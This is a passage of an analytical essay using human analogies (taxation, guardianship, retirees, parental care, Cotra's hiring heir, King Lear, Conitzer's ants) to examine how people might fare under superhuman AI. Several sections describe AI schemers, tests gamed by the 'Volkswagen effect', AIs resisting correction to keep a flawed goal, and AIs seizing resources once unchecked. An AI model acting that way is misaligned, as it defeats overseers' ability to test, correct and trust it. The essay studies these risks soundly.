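*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this reasoning to a superhuman AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc, which people own and produce, and it can either buy it or steal it. Thompson begins with a government that can still punish the AI. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. Thompson then weakens the people's position in three steps.

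First, he supposes that no government can punish the AI but that equally strong AIs control the surrounding areas. If the local AI takes everything, people will move some of their production to a rival that takes less. An AI that cares enough about future income will therefore take a smaller share and keep its people. This fails if the AIs collude, or if people can't move.

Next, he supposes that people are trapped under a single AI. It still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose all they make have little reason to make much. The economist Mancur Olson used the same reasoning to explain why a ruler who expects to stay in power taxes his subjects rather than plundering them. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and *T* the amount it gets every year from a tax that leaves people willing to work.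 Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what one unit of zinc next year is worth to the AI today. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. Then:

- taxing forever is worth *T* / (1 − δ)
- stealing is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI can steal all 100 now and take 10 in each later year, or tax people 40 every year. It will tax if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. With a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 tonnes and stealing only 190. With a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110, so an impatient AI steals.

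Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that designers who give AIs only short-term goals, in the hope of making them safer, might make powerful ones more predatory. But an AI can also be impatient because it expects its owner to shut it down or a rival to replace it, especially where new models overtake old ones every few months.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. If people build up a large stock of zinc, the AI will steal it, so they threaten to produce only enough for their own use. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, and the little that people have isn't worth taking. To get more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

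Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raiding people who produce only for themselves is worth 5 to the AI, turning to other work is worth 20, and buying a full supply of zinc is worth 50. The zinc arrives only after the AI has paid, so the AI discounts the 50 by a factor β. It pays if 50β is at least 20, so β must be at least 0.4. If β is lower, the AI turns to other work and leaves people alone at subsistence. Thompson's payoffs give people their best possible result when the AI pays in advance, although he writes that they become worse off with each step of his argument.

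The threat works only if people can stop working. An AI that could watch everyone and punish the idle might force them to produce. Thompson replies that a patient slave-owner would feed, heal and even educate its slaves if this increased their output. But in the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births during much of the eighteenth century. Although the planters needed labour, they could replace any particular labourer, and they bought new captives from Africa to take the place of those who died.

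Replacement would also change the result for the trapped people in the third version. In the example, stealing ruins later income because only people can produce zinc. If the AI could seize the mines and run them with robots for a net 60 tonnes a year, stealing would be worth 640 tonnes at a δ of 0.9, compared with 400 from taxing. Greater patience would widen this gap, because the AI gets more from stealing in every later year as well as in the first.

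Thompson excludes this case by assuming that the tax brings in more than the AI could get each year after a theft. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that a party who is better at everything still gains by leaving some work to others. The AI might be better than people at mining zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power. But horses still had a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived. They disappeared from farms because they cost more to feed than their work was worth, and people need food, land and energy too.

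In his conclusion, Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay as the harm grew. But however hard they try, people might have nothing to pay with, just as gorillas have nothing to offer loggers. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that AIs with basic legal rights would find repeated trade with people more profitable than violence. This proposal faces a similar difficulty because, according to Assadi, it assumes that AIs will still want human labour.

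An AI that gives no weight to human welfare may still be perfectly aligned with its owner, though not with people in general. If a mining company's owner is indifferent to the people who live above the ore, and his AI does whatever he wants, Thompson's model applies equally well to the two of them and to a rogue machine.

### Guardians and trustees

Unlike the people in most of Thompson's cases, adults under guardianship are protected by laws that the strong must obey. If a woman with dementia can no longer manage her affairs, a court can appoint a guardian who decides where she lives, what treatment she receives and how to spend her money. The guardian must act in her interest and report to the court. Her position is similar to a child's, except that it is probably permanent.

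Many guardians are relatives who do the job conscientiously. An estimated 1.3 million American adults have guardians, but many states can't give a reliable count, so nobody knows how often the system fails. In Nevada, the professional guardian April Parks took control of old people's homes and savings with a court's approval. She went to prison in 2019 for exploiting them, after relatives and local journalists drew attention to her. The singer Britney Spears was under a similar arrangement for thirteen years, during which she recorded albums and performed regularly in Las Vegas. It ended in 2021, after she told a judge that it was abusive. Millions of fans had taken up her cause, which is support that an old woman in a nursing home doesn't have.

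States have also acted as trustees for whole peoples. In 1831, a year before its judgment in favour of the Cherokee, the US Supreme Court compared the relation between tribes and the federal government to that of "a ward to its guardian". The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) describes how the government held title to about 11 million acres for individual owners, collected the income from grazing, timber, oil and minerals, and was supposed to pass it on to them. According to POGO's *Crime of Century*, the arrangement went back to the Dawes Act of 1887, which treated Native Americans as incapable of real ownership.

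Elouise Cobell had found the Blackfeet Nation's accounts in chaos when she was its treasurer, and in 1996 she led a lawsuit against the government. The government admitted that it didn't know how many accounts it was meant to manage, or how much most of them should contain. The Treasury had allowed staff to destroy records more than six years and seven months old. In 1999 a judge found that the government had breached its duties, and he later ordered it to reconstruct the accounts. Congress responded by suspending any duty to do so for about a year, on the ground that the work could cost more than $6 billion.

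The two sides disagreed about how much money was missing. The government's figures showed that it had credited individual accounts with only 77% of the money it collected. The account holders claimed a shortfall of $3.6 billion over 122 years, plus about $43.4 billion for what the government had gained by using the money. The government answered that part of the missing 23% had belonged to tribes and others. In 2008 a judge awarded $455.6 million, about 1% of the total claim. An appeals court sent the case back the following year, and the parties then settled for $3.4 billion.

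Of this, $1.5 billion went to a fund for the account holders and $1.9 billion to a programme for buying small shares of land, according to Agri-Pulse's *Interior Secretary Salazar announces final steps on Cobell settlement* (2012). The Congressional Research Service puts the split at $1.4 billion and $2 billion. As many as half a million people were due payments, according to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar and Associate Attorney General Perrelli Applaud Final Approval* (2011), so the fund for account holders comes to about $3,000 each before legal costs. The settlement became final in 2012, sixteen years after the suit began.

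The account holders had legal rights throughout, and without the courts they might have received nothing. But their trustee also kept the records, and another branch of the same government decided how much to spend on checking them. Bailey reports Hanson's remark that people already live with "superhuman psychopaths", meaning corporations, and are not all dead. One reason the article gives for their survival is that outsiders must audit a corporation's books. For most of a century, the account holders had no effective auditor. People whose AIs managed their property might not have one either, if only another AI from the same company could understand the accounts.

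### Retirees among more productive workers

Retirees are the most hopeful comparison, because they no longer produce much and still do well. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson contrasts them with people of working age, who would look for a country that valued their skills, whereas retirees depend on others respecting what they own. Dwarkesh argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that if AIs outcompete people at all work, humanity's entire stake in the future rests on the survival of today's laws, contracts and property rights.

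Assadi tries to explain why AIs would respect idle owners. He estimates Alaska's private and state wealth at about $1 trillion and notes that the other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it. He argues that they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. He cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks seized land and factories. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

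Filan objects that Alaskans work and invest, whereas people in this future would not. So the AIs could seize the property of those who produce nothing and leave everyone else's alone, without giving any productive AI a reason to stop working. Assadi replies that every AI will eventually become obsolete. A model that still works today would not want a rule that allows others to rob the unproductive, because it will be unproductive itself when better models arrive. Filan wonders whether AIs might instead upgrade themselves indefinitely and so never become obsolete.

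The reply also requires AIs to own property and care about keeping it. Intent-aligned AIs might own nothing and want only what their principals want. The fear of being next would then have to come from the principals, who are people with property. This may be a stronger protection than Assadi's, since a human owner of AIs resembles other humans more than any AI does. But these owners could still exclude people who have no AIs from that protection.

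Filan also worries that property rights are easier to break than to restore. He imagines each AI having a 0.5% chance of seizing something, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would seize something is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assadi answers that AIs might police one another. He still puts the risk of an outcome like extinction or human slavery at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs receive property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't.

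Retirees have much more than property rights to protect them. They vote, often at higher rates than the young. Many have children who would object if the state robbed them, and nearly every worker expects to be old one day. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people over 60 suffers some form of abuse each year. Retirees can also lose the value of their savings without any theft. German savers kept their legal claims during the inflation of 1923, but the money became worthless. Even AIs that always respected property rights could bid up the price of land and energy until human savings bought very little. A milder example is the aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who kept much of their land while power moved elsewhere.

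### What the cases have in common

The table compares these relations with childhood. "Balance" means that the strong are roughly equal to one another, so some of them could restrain the rest.

| Weak party | Care | Outside protection | Balance | Usefulness | Legal rights | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young children | Strong | Good in public, poor at home | Yes | Mostly later | Many | Nearly all survive, many suffer violence |
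| Gorillas | Some, from a distance | Rangers in some areas | Yes | Tourism | Few | Endangered, with one recovery |
| Chickens | Little | Little | Yes | High | Few | Numerous, with short and poor lives |
| Honeybees | Little | Little | Yes | High, if healthy | Few | Keepers maintain the colonies |
| Pets | Strong if wanted | Some | Yes | Company | Few | Mostly comfortable, dependent on the owner |
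| Conquered peoples | Little | Rare | Varies | Taxes and labour, or only land | Weakly enforced | From taxation to near-destruction |
| Adults under guardianship | Varies | Courts, often with little information | Yes | Sometimes their money | Many | Unknown, with some serious abuse |
| Native American trust account holders | Little | Courts, slowly | Partly | Income from their land | Many on paper | Lost money, partly repaid |
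| Retirees | From family | Strong | Yes | Little | Full, with a vote | Mostly safe and comfortable |

The balance column shows that a balance of power among the strong does little by itself to protect the weak. Billions of people of roughly equal strength live around chickens, but this does not help the chickens because few of those people want to take their side. A world with many AIs could likewise be multipolar and still offer people no protection, if none of the AIs or their principals cared what happened to them.

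Nine hand-picked relations can't show how likely any outcome is. Choosing small countries among large ones, or patients among doctors, would have made the table more encouraging, and choosing extinct species would have made it less so. The protections also tend to occur together. Retirees have almost all of them, so it is hard to tell which ones they could do without. But a single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Chickens show that being needed is not enough for a good life, and the Cherokee show that legal rights are not enough. Retirees show that the strong don't always get rid of people who no longer produce anything.

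Most of the strong parties in the table also weren't aligned with the weak ones, in either sense. Chicken farmers and settlers had their own aims, and nobody had shaped them to serve chickens or Tasmanians. These cases are therefore better evidence about misaligned AI, or about loyal AI with an indifferent owner, than about AI that aims at the good of people in general. Children, wanted pets and retirees are closer to that last situation, and they do best. Retirees also resemble the builders of AI in a way the others don't, because they raised the workers who now support them and wrote many of the laws those workers obey.

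## Can alignment do what parental care does?

Children, wanted pets and retirees do well largely because somebody stronger wants them to. Parents evolved to feel this way, but AI systems will have something like this feeling only if their builders manage to instill it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks builders should be trying much harder to do so.

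### A baby who controls her mother

Hinton made his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Technology companies were trying to keep people dominant and AI submissive, and he said, "That's not going to work" (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He thinks systems much smarter than people will find ways around any control. He also expects AI agents to try to stay alive and gain more control, since both help with almost any other goal. The only case he could name in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

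The baby has this power because of how evolution shaped the mother. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton explains that a mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, that hormones reward her for looking after it, and, most importantly, that she really cares about it. She also wants the best for her child however capable the child is. That matters for people, who might have little to offer a superhuman AI in return for its care.

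An AI that could rewrite its own code could also delete its concern for people. Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). The same reasoning applies to any AI that cares about people's welfare, because it will judge a change to its own code by how the change would affect people, and deleting its concern would be bad for them.

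But the same reasoning applies to any goal, including one that is slightly wrong. Suppose builders wanted an AI to care about people's welfare and it came to care only about their comfort. It would resist correction for the same reason Hinton's AI would resist corruption, since people would be less comfortable if it also cared about other things. His argument therefore shows that the right kind of care would last once builders had instilled it, and makes it more important that they get it right.

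Hinton repeated the proposal several times in 2026. In Toronto he said AIs should "care more about us than they do about themselves", and on one of his slides he hoped they would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* also quotes him calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far". In New York he complained that everybody was trying to make AI more intelligent and almost nobody was trying to make it care.

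"Control" overstates the baby's influence over her mother. Her mother feeds her when she cries from hunger, but holds her still when she cries because a nurse is about to vaccinate her. The mother learns from the crying that something is wrong, then decides what to do. She acts for the baby's welfare, not on her instructions, so in the terms used here Hinton is asking for something close to value alignment. The baby also can't dismiss her mother, and adults might mind having a caretaker they can't dismiss more than babies do.

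Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was offering a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, "objective-driven AI". LeCun wants to build AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed limits. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the limits include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules such as not running people over. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn* quotes him comparing these limits to the instincts of animals and humans.

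Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun suggests. Hinton said that submission would not work, and in Tenerife he said that people should think of AIs as their mothers, not their assistants. Submission and empathy can also conflict. If a man orders his AI to do something that will ruin him, a submissive AI obeys and an empathetic one hesitates. A system with both limits therefore needs a rule about which comes first.

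### Whether software can care

Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, while a company may train a new model in months. This is a fair reason to doubt that companies will soon train models that care about people, but it doesn't show that training can't produce care. Evolution produced care without aiming at kindness, whereas trainers can reward kindness directly. They can also try again when a model turns out badly, at least while the model is too weak to stop them. Care can also extend well beyond kin, as it does in adoptive families.

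Hinton himself worries about a different effect of selection. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton thinks competition between warring bands made our ancestors loyal to their own group and very nasty to others. He expects that companies racing to build the smartest AI will produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". On this view, companies could train AI to care, but they have little reason to spend money on it when a rival is spending everything on intelligence.

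Other critics doubt that software could have maternal instincts. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that these instincts in humans are tied to chemistry, physiology and the nervous system. Computers have no hormones, for example. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Lichtenberg, denies that today's language models are beings of any kind. He calls them "interactive fiction" that companies train to predict what actual beings would say.

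These objections are not decisive, because a mother keeps her baby alive by reliably getting up, feeding her and taking her to a doctor, whatever the mother feels. If an AI did the equivalent for people in every situation, they would be just as safe with it whether or not it felt anything. An AI without any inner life could still design a weapon or run a power grid badly, so Lichtenberg seems mistaken in writing that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about AI being a new kind of being.

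Thagard's point does matter in unfamiliar situations. A mother who has never seen a house fire will still carry her child out of one, because her concern isn't tied to a list of dangers. An AI that had only learned to copy caring behaviour might fail in a situation unlike anything in its training. Nobody has shown how to prevent this in a superhuman AI. Hinton admits the technical details are unclear, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity*.

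Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether humans have a maternal instinct at all. Sarah Hrdy, who studied infant killing among langurs, argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment to her newborn depends partly on her circumstances, such as how much help she can expect. Her argument fits the history of Greek and Roman parents who abandoned infants, and it contradicts Hinton's claim that a mother's care is unconditional. Builders who want an AI's care to be unconditional will need to improve on what evolution produced in human mothers.

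Mothers are not always safe either. Some of the harm parents do comes from exhaustion and anger, which software need not have. The rest comes from parents who mean well but are wrong about what is good for the child. A mother who is wrong in this way harms her own few children, and a grandmother or teacher may talk her out of it. A similar mistake in a popular AI model could affect hundreds of millions of people at once.

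The comparison also assumes that women are the ones who care and sacrifice themselves. In a summary, Rogelberg explicitly attributes the qualities Hinton wants to "traditional femininity". The argument can easily drop this assumption, since fathers, adoptive parents and grandparents also care for children. TechCentral.ie makes the more serious criticism that the important divide is one of power rather than gender. A small, privileged group builds AI, and the systems reflect the outlook of that group and its funders. An AI that "cares" will therefore follow an idea of care that most of the people it cares for had no part in choosing.

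Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" at the same conference. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. Good mothers eventually want that for their children too, but a mother of a two-year-old is right to make nearly all the decisions. Whether an AI should treat adults this way depends on exactly what its builders align it to.

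### Three things an AI could aim at

A man with a gambling habit might tell the AI that manages his affairs to move his whole pension into a betting account. When the pension is gone, he might tell it to frighten his elderly aunt into lending him money. The first request mainly harms him, while the second harms someone else.

An AI that cared for him as the mother in Hinton's analogy cares for her baby would probably refuse on Monday, or delay until he had calmed down. On Friday its response would depend on whom it cared about. Mothers have hidden sons from the police and lied for them in court. An AI this devoted to one man might also refuse, because threatening an aunt is likely to get him into trouble, but it would lose that reason if it were sure nobody would find out. The aunt is safe only if the AI cares about her too. When Hinton says that AIs should care about "us", he doesn't distinguish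 an AI that cares about everyone from millions of AIs that each care about their own user, as parents care about their own children.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik sees care differently. *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* starts from the problem that AI is hard to align with human goals when those goals conflict and people often don't know what they want. Gopnik herself would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she scrolls anyway. She argues that parents have always had to raise intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Parents pass on what earlier generations learned, and they give children a protected place to try out new goals of their own. Teachers and therapists do something similar for adults.

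In Gopnik's essay, humans are the carers and AIs are the children, the reverse of Hinton's arrangement, but her account of care is useful in his arrangement too. She contrasts care with the social contract, in which independent people trade off their interests against each other's. A carer instead extends her own interests to include those of the person she looks after, and she works to turn somebody who can't yet make decisions into somebody who can.

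A carer of this kind would talk to the gambler on Monday rather than simply refuse him. She would ask what he hoped to win, show him what the odds meant for his old age, and perhaps suggest that he wait a week. If he still wanted to go ahead, she might let him, since he is an adult and it is his pension. Some people will ruin themselves this way, a risk that Hinton's mother avoids. On Friday the ideal of helping somebody pursue his own goals gives no clear answer, because his goal is to frighten the aunt. Parents deal with this by teaching children not to hurt others, and Gopnik observes that the goals children grow up with have by and large served the whole community so far. An AI could try to teach the gambler the same lesson, but many adults would object to being brought up by a machine.

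Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that alignment "is not about loving humanity". He would rather have AI comply with a detailed written specification, much as companies and officials comply with laws, than decide what is good for people. The AI should follow the specification precisely where it is clear, and otherwise follow its spirit in a way that ordinary people, such as jurors, would find reasonable. Barak trusts ordinary people more than experts in ethics to judge this. He mentions the logician Kurt Gödel, who claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak writes that an AI should be clever enough to see such a loophole but should be reasonable and not use it.

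On Monday this AI would look for a rule. If the specification lets adults spend their own money after one clear warning, the AI gives the gambler one clear warning. If no rule applies, the AI considers what a jury would think of a financial adviser who carried out the order. Barak's colleague Wojciech Zaremba wanted to add "lovingly" to the standard, so that an AI wouldn't blindly help users harm themselves. Barak thinks "reasonable" already covers this, because ordinary people have basic empathy. On Friday the AI refuses if the specification forbids threats, as any decent specification would.

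How an AI behaves then depends on its specification and on whoever writes it. Barak accepts that somebody could write a specification that tells an AI to do maximum harm, but thinks humanity could survive even that. He also accepts that following rules has a drawback in ordinary cases, where the specification isn't malicious. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be certain. An AI of Barak's kind would not overrule its chain of command for moral reasons, so it would have to pass the warning on if the rules said so. Barak still prefers to let AIs follow rules and leave it to people to write, change and sometimes break them.

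How much this costs depends on how often an AI's moral judgement would be right. Let *q* be the chance that it is right when it wants to overrule its instructions, *B* the harm it prevents if it is right, and *H* the harm it causes if it is wrong. Overruling is worthwhile on average when

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *H*

This is the same as *q* > *H* / (*B* + *H*). If a mistaken intervention does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the AI has to be right more than 90% of the time. *H* could be very large, because many copies of one model may make the same mistake. A superhuman AI might still be right often enough, and then Barak's rule would do more harm than good. But people would want to know *q* before they let an AI overrule them, and it is hard to measure how often an AI is right about questions that people can't answer themselves.

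### Judging from below

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, illustrates this difficulty in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). In her example, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no parents or other adult he trusts. He has to hire someone to run the company, manage his fortune and look after him. He can't read CVs or check references, so he must rely on interviews and trial tasks he thinks up himself. Because he is so rich, a great many people apply.

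Cotra sorts the applicants into three types. Saints want to help the boy and look after his long-term interests. Sycophants will do whatever makes him happy for now or satisfies the letter of his instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes. The boy can't identify the saints by asking applicants how they would run the business, because he can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Watching them work for a week won't expose a schemer, who will behave perfectly for that long. If he chooses badly, he may lose everything before he is old enough to see his mistake.

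His tests can even make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 applicants are saints and the other 90 are sycophants and schemers. The boy passes anyone he likes. Saints sometimes tell him he can't have what he wants, so only 80% of them pass, compared with 95% of the others. About 94 people pass, and 8 of them are saints. If he picks at random from those who pass, his chance of getting a saint is about 8.6%, compared with 10% without any test.

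In Cotra's story the boy stands for the people who train AI, and his hiring process stands for training, in which people reward behaviour that looks good to them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trainers, who can run millions of tests, look inside the model, and use other AIs to help them judge. The boy can't do any of this. Barak thinks that looking inside will never be reliable enough to control an AI, though it may help to show whether one training method produces more deception than another. Hinton fears that even this limited insight may not last. He told his audience in Tenerife that AIs may start to think in more efficient languages that people can't follow, and that there isn't much time left to act while people still understand them.

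Ordinary children don't have to choose their parents. Natural selection and the law mostly determine who cares for them, and a baby with a good mother is safe without knowing it. So the fact that children usually fare well doesn't show that the weak can pick trustworthy protectors. People who build AI are much more like Cotra's heir than like a child in an ordinary family.

An applicant who behaves well only while the boy is watching is dishonest. Hinton calls the AI version the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly until they were over. An AI that recognised a safety test could likewise behave better until the test ended. But people could misjudge an AI even if it never pretended. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls this the "King Lear problem" in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022).

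In Shakespeare's play, Lear decides to give up his kingdom and asks his three daughters how much they love him. Two flatter him and receive half the kingdom each, while the third refuses and gets nothing. Lear keeps the title of king and a hundred knights, but he now depends on the two daughters to respect this arrangement. One tells him to dismiss fifty knights, the other will accept only twenty-five, and soon they ask why he needs any. Depending on two daughters rather than one doesn't help him, because they agree about the knights.

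The daughters lied, but Karnofsky's point holds even when nobody lies. It is hard to tell how people will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen how they act without it, and they may not know themselves. An AI could be helpful and honest for years while people could switch it off, then behave differently once they couldn't, even if it had never planned to change. People couldn't learn this from its record, because the record would include no case in which they were unable to switch it off.

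One response is to hand over power gradually. Lear could have given each daughter a village and watched how she treated the old people there. This would have been a better test than a speech, but a daughter who runs a village still answers to the king. At some point he has to take a step he can't reverse, and his evidence will come from before it.

Parental care has been tested harder than any AI has, because natural selection acted on how parents behaved when they actually had almost complete power over their babies. This was possible because each failure killed one child and the species survived. People can't train a superhuman AI this way, since a single failure by an AI with real power over everyone might leave no chance to try again.

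### What ants could ask of humans

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, thinks a large enough gap in intelligence would leave people in trouble even if they solved all of this and superhuman AI did what they wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he asks what would happen if ants had somehow aligned humans with themselves. He assumes the alignment works and that humans do what ants would want, in terms that ants can grasp. He then writes seven short fictional memoirs in the voices of these humans.

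In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and throw spears at anteaters. They are devoted and content. When ants begin to die of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, because they have studied only the ants' tasks. In the second, humans may act as they like and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so they can release the animals beside the ants and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have foreseen this and wouldn't understand it if somebody explained.

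The next three memoirs give the humans knowledge but restrict how they use it. Humans who study only in their free time identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but carry on building bridges. Humans who may only give information can tell ants where food is, but can't explain infection. Humans who may only do things that ants would recognise lead infected ants away from the colony, which slows the fungus for a while. They could develop a drug against it, but they may not because no ant could understand it, so the colonies collapse.

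The sixth group of humans may do anything except change the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing of the sun. The ants know nothing about it and can never leave Earth, because a hill in space would not be a proper ant hill. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much argument, it decides to send some ants off at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. An ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant, so Conitzer doubts that there is any right answer for the council to find.

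If humans do only what ants can conceive, the ants die of something humans could have cured. If humans go further, the ants have to trust them, and humans decide what is good for ants. Conitzer admits that some people might find a few of these outcomes acceptable. He also considers whether the gap between superhuman AI and people might be smaller than the gap between people and ants, so that people could follow the AI's reasoning with enough effort and help. He isn't confident of this, and points out that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, nobody has a good intuitive grasp of it.

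People do have a large advantage over ants because they know there are things they don't understand. A patient can't follow every step of her heart operation, but she can tell the surgeon that she wants to live, that she fears a stroke more than pain, and that he should stop if something unexpected turns up. She describes the result she wants and leaves the method to him. If she describes the result badly, this can go wrong, as it did with the anteaters. But she can complain afterwards and choose another surgeon next time, and no ant in the memoirs can do either. Her advantage would shrink as AI began to offer choices between results she couldn't picture.

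Babies are closer to ants in this respect. A baby does not know what measles is, but her mother has her vaccinated anyway. People accept this partly because the mother was once a child herself, and partly because the baby will grow up and can then say whether her mother was right. Nearly all grown children are glad they were vaccinated. People could not make that judgment about an AI that acted for their good in ways they could never understand. Conitzer suggests that people might be more comfortable leaving such decisions to an AI if there are objective facts about right and wrong, because a superhuman AI could probably discover them better than people can. He adds in a footnote that people might not like the answer, for instance if it were right to let humanity slowly die out and fill the universe with lizards.

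### What reliable alignment would settle

If we assume that AI is reliably aligned, several of these difficulties disappear. It no longer matters whether training can do what evolution did, or whether software can have instincts, because the AI behaves as it should either way. The assumption also rules out Cotra's schemers and any AI that, like Lear's daughters, changes once it has power, since such an AI was never reliably aligned.

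Sycophants are harder to rule out. If the eight-year-old wanted to close the company's accounts department and build a water slide, an intent-aligned manager would do so. The boy needs a manager who cares how his life goes. Builders could aim for either kind of alignment, so assuming that AI systems are aligned doesn't establish that they care in this way. Aligned systems could also make honest mistakes, like those of a parent who believes in smacking.

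Conitzer's problem remains in full, because he assumed from the start that alignment works. The problem would be minor if superhuman AI were like a brilliant colleague who explains things patiently, but serious if its abilities exceeded people's by as much as he imagines. The gambler's aunt is still at risk from any AI whose loyalty or care extends only to her nephew.

Even if the heir did hire a saint, he wouldn't know that she was one. He might dismiss her the first time she refused him something, or give the same trust to the next applicant, who wasn't a saint. Likewise, even if a world had many reliably aligned AIs, people might not be able to tell them apart from one that wasn't. Hinton told Zhao that if one AI mother went bad, it would take other AI mothers to keep her under control.

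## When most AIs are aligned but some are not

Hinton would rely on other AI mothers to stop one that goes bad, much as we rely on other adults to stop a parent who hurts a child. Some AIs probably will go bad, because "reliably aligned" can hardly mean perfectly aligned. Even reliable cars sometimes break down, and a city with enough of them has a breakdown every day.

### Rare failures among millions of agents

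Suppose *N* agents are at work, and each has a probability *p* of failing in a given year. To fail here means to pursue something nobody asked for and resist correction, which is worse than making an honest mistake. If the failures are independent, so that one agent's failure makes no other failure more likely, we should expect *Np* of them a year. The chance of none at all is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. For ten million agents, this gives:

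| Chance that one agent fails in a year | Expected failures | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 99% |

Ten million is a plausible number. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it.

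The failure rate in the middle row of the table is roughly that of flying. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* puts the rate for commercial aviation at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre by a factor of about a hundred, and Barak thinks making AI safe is harder, because there is less time and far more can go wrong. Even at one failure in ten million, the chance of getting through ten years without a failure is about 1 in 22,000.

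So people need a world that can survive some failures, and in one sense they already have one. Several hundred thousand people die by homicide each year, so very roughly one adult in ten thousand kills somebody in a given year, about ten times the failure rate in the top row. Society survives this because a typical killer has the strength of one person, kills one person, and then faces everybody else.

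Another reason individuals have done limited harm, according to Amodei, is that the people able to do the most seldom want to. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a good career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but Amodei notes that a contagious weapon was beyond its abilities. A superhuman AI whose alignment failed could have both the biologist's skill and the cult's aims, so a hundred such AIs would be much more dangerous than a hundred murderers.

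### Failures that come together

The table assumes independence, which is doubtful for software. Ten million agents might be two million copies each of five models. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes all its copies fail in the same circumstances. The chance that at least one of the five has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. So there is a 4.9% chance that at least a fifth of the world's agents fail together.

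If ten million agents instead each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures would be the same, 100,000. But the actual number would almost certainly be between 99,000 and 101,000, and people could prepare for that as insurers prepare for car accidents. With five models, usually no agents fail, but when any do, at least two million fail at once. A good record is also much less reassuring with five models. If a flaw shows only in rare circumstances, a flawed model looks the same as a sound one until those circumstances arise.

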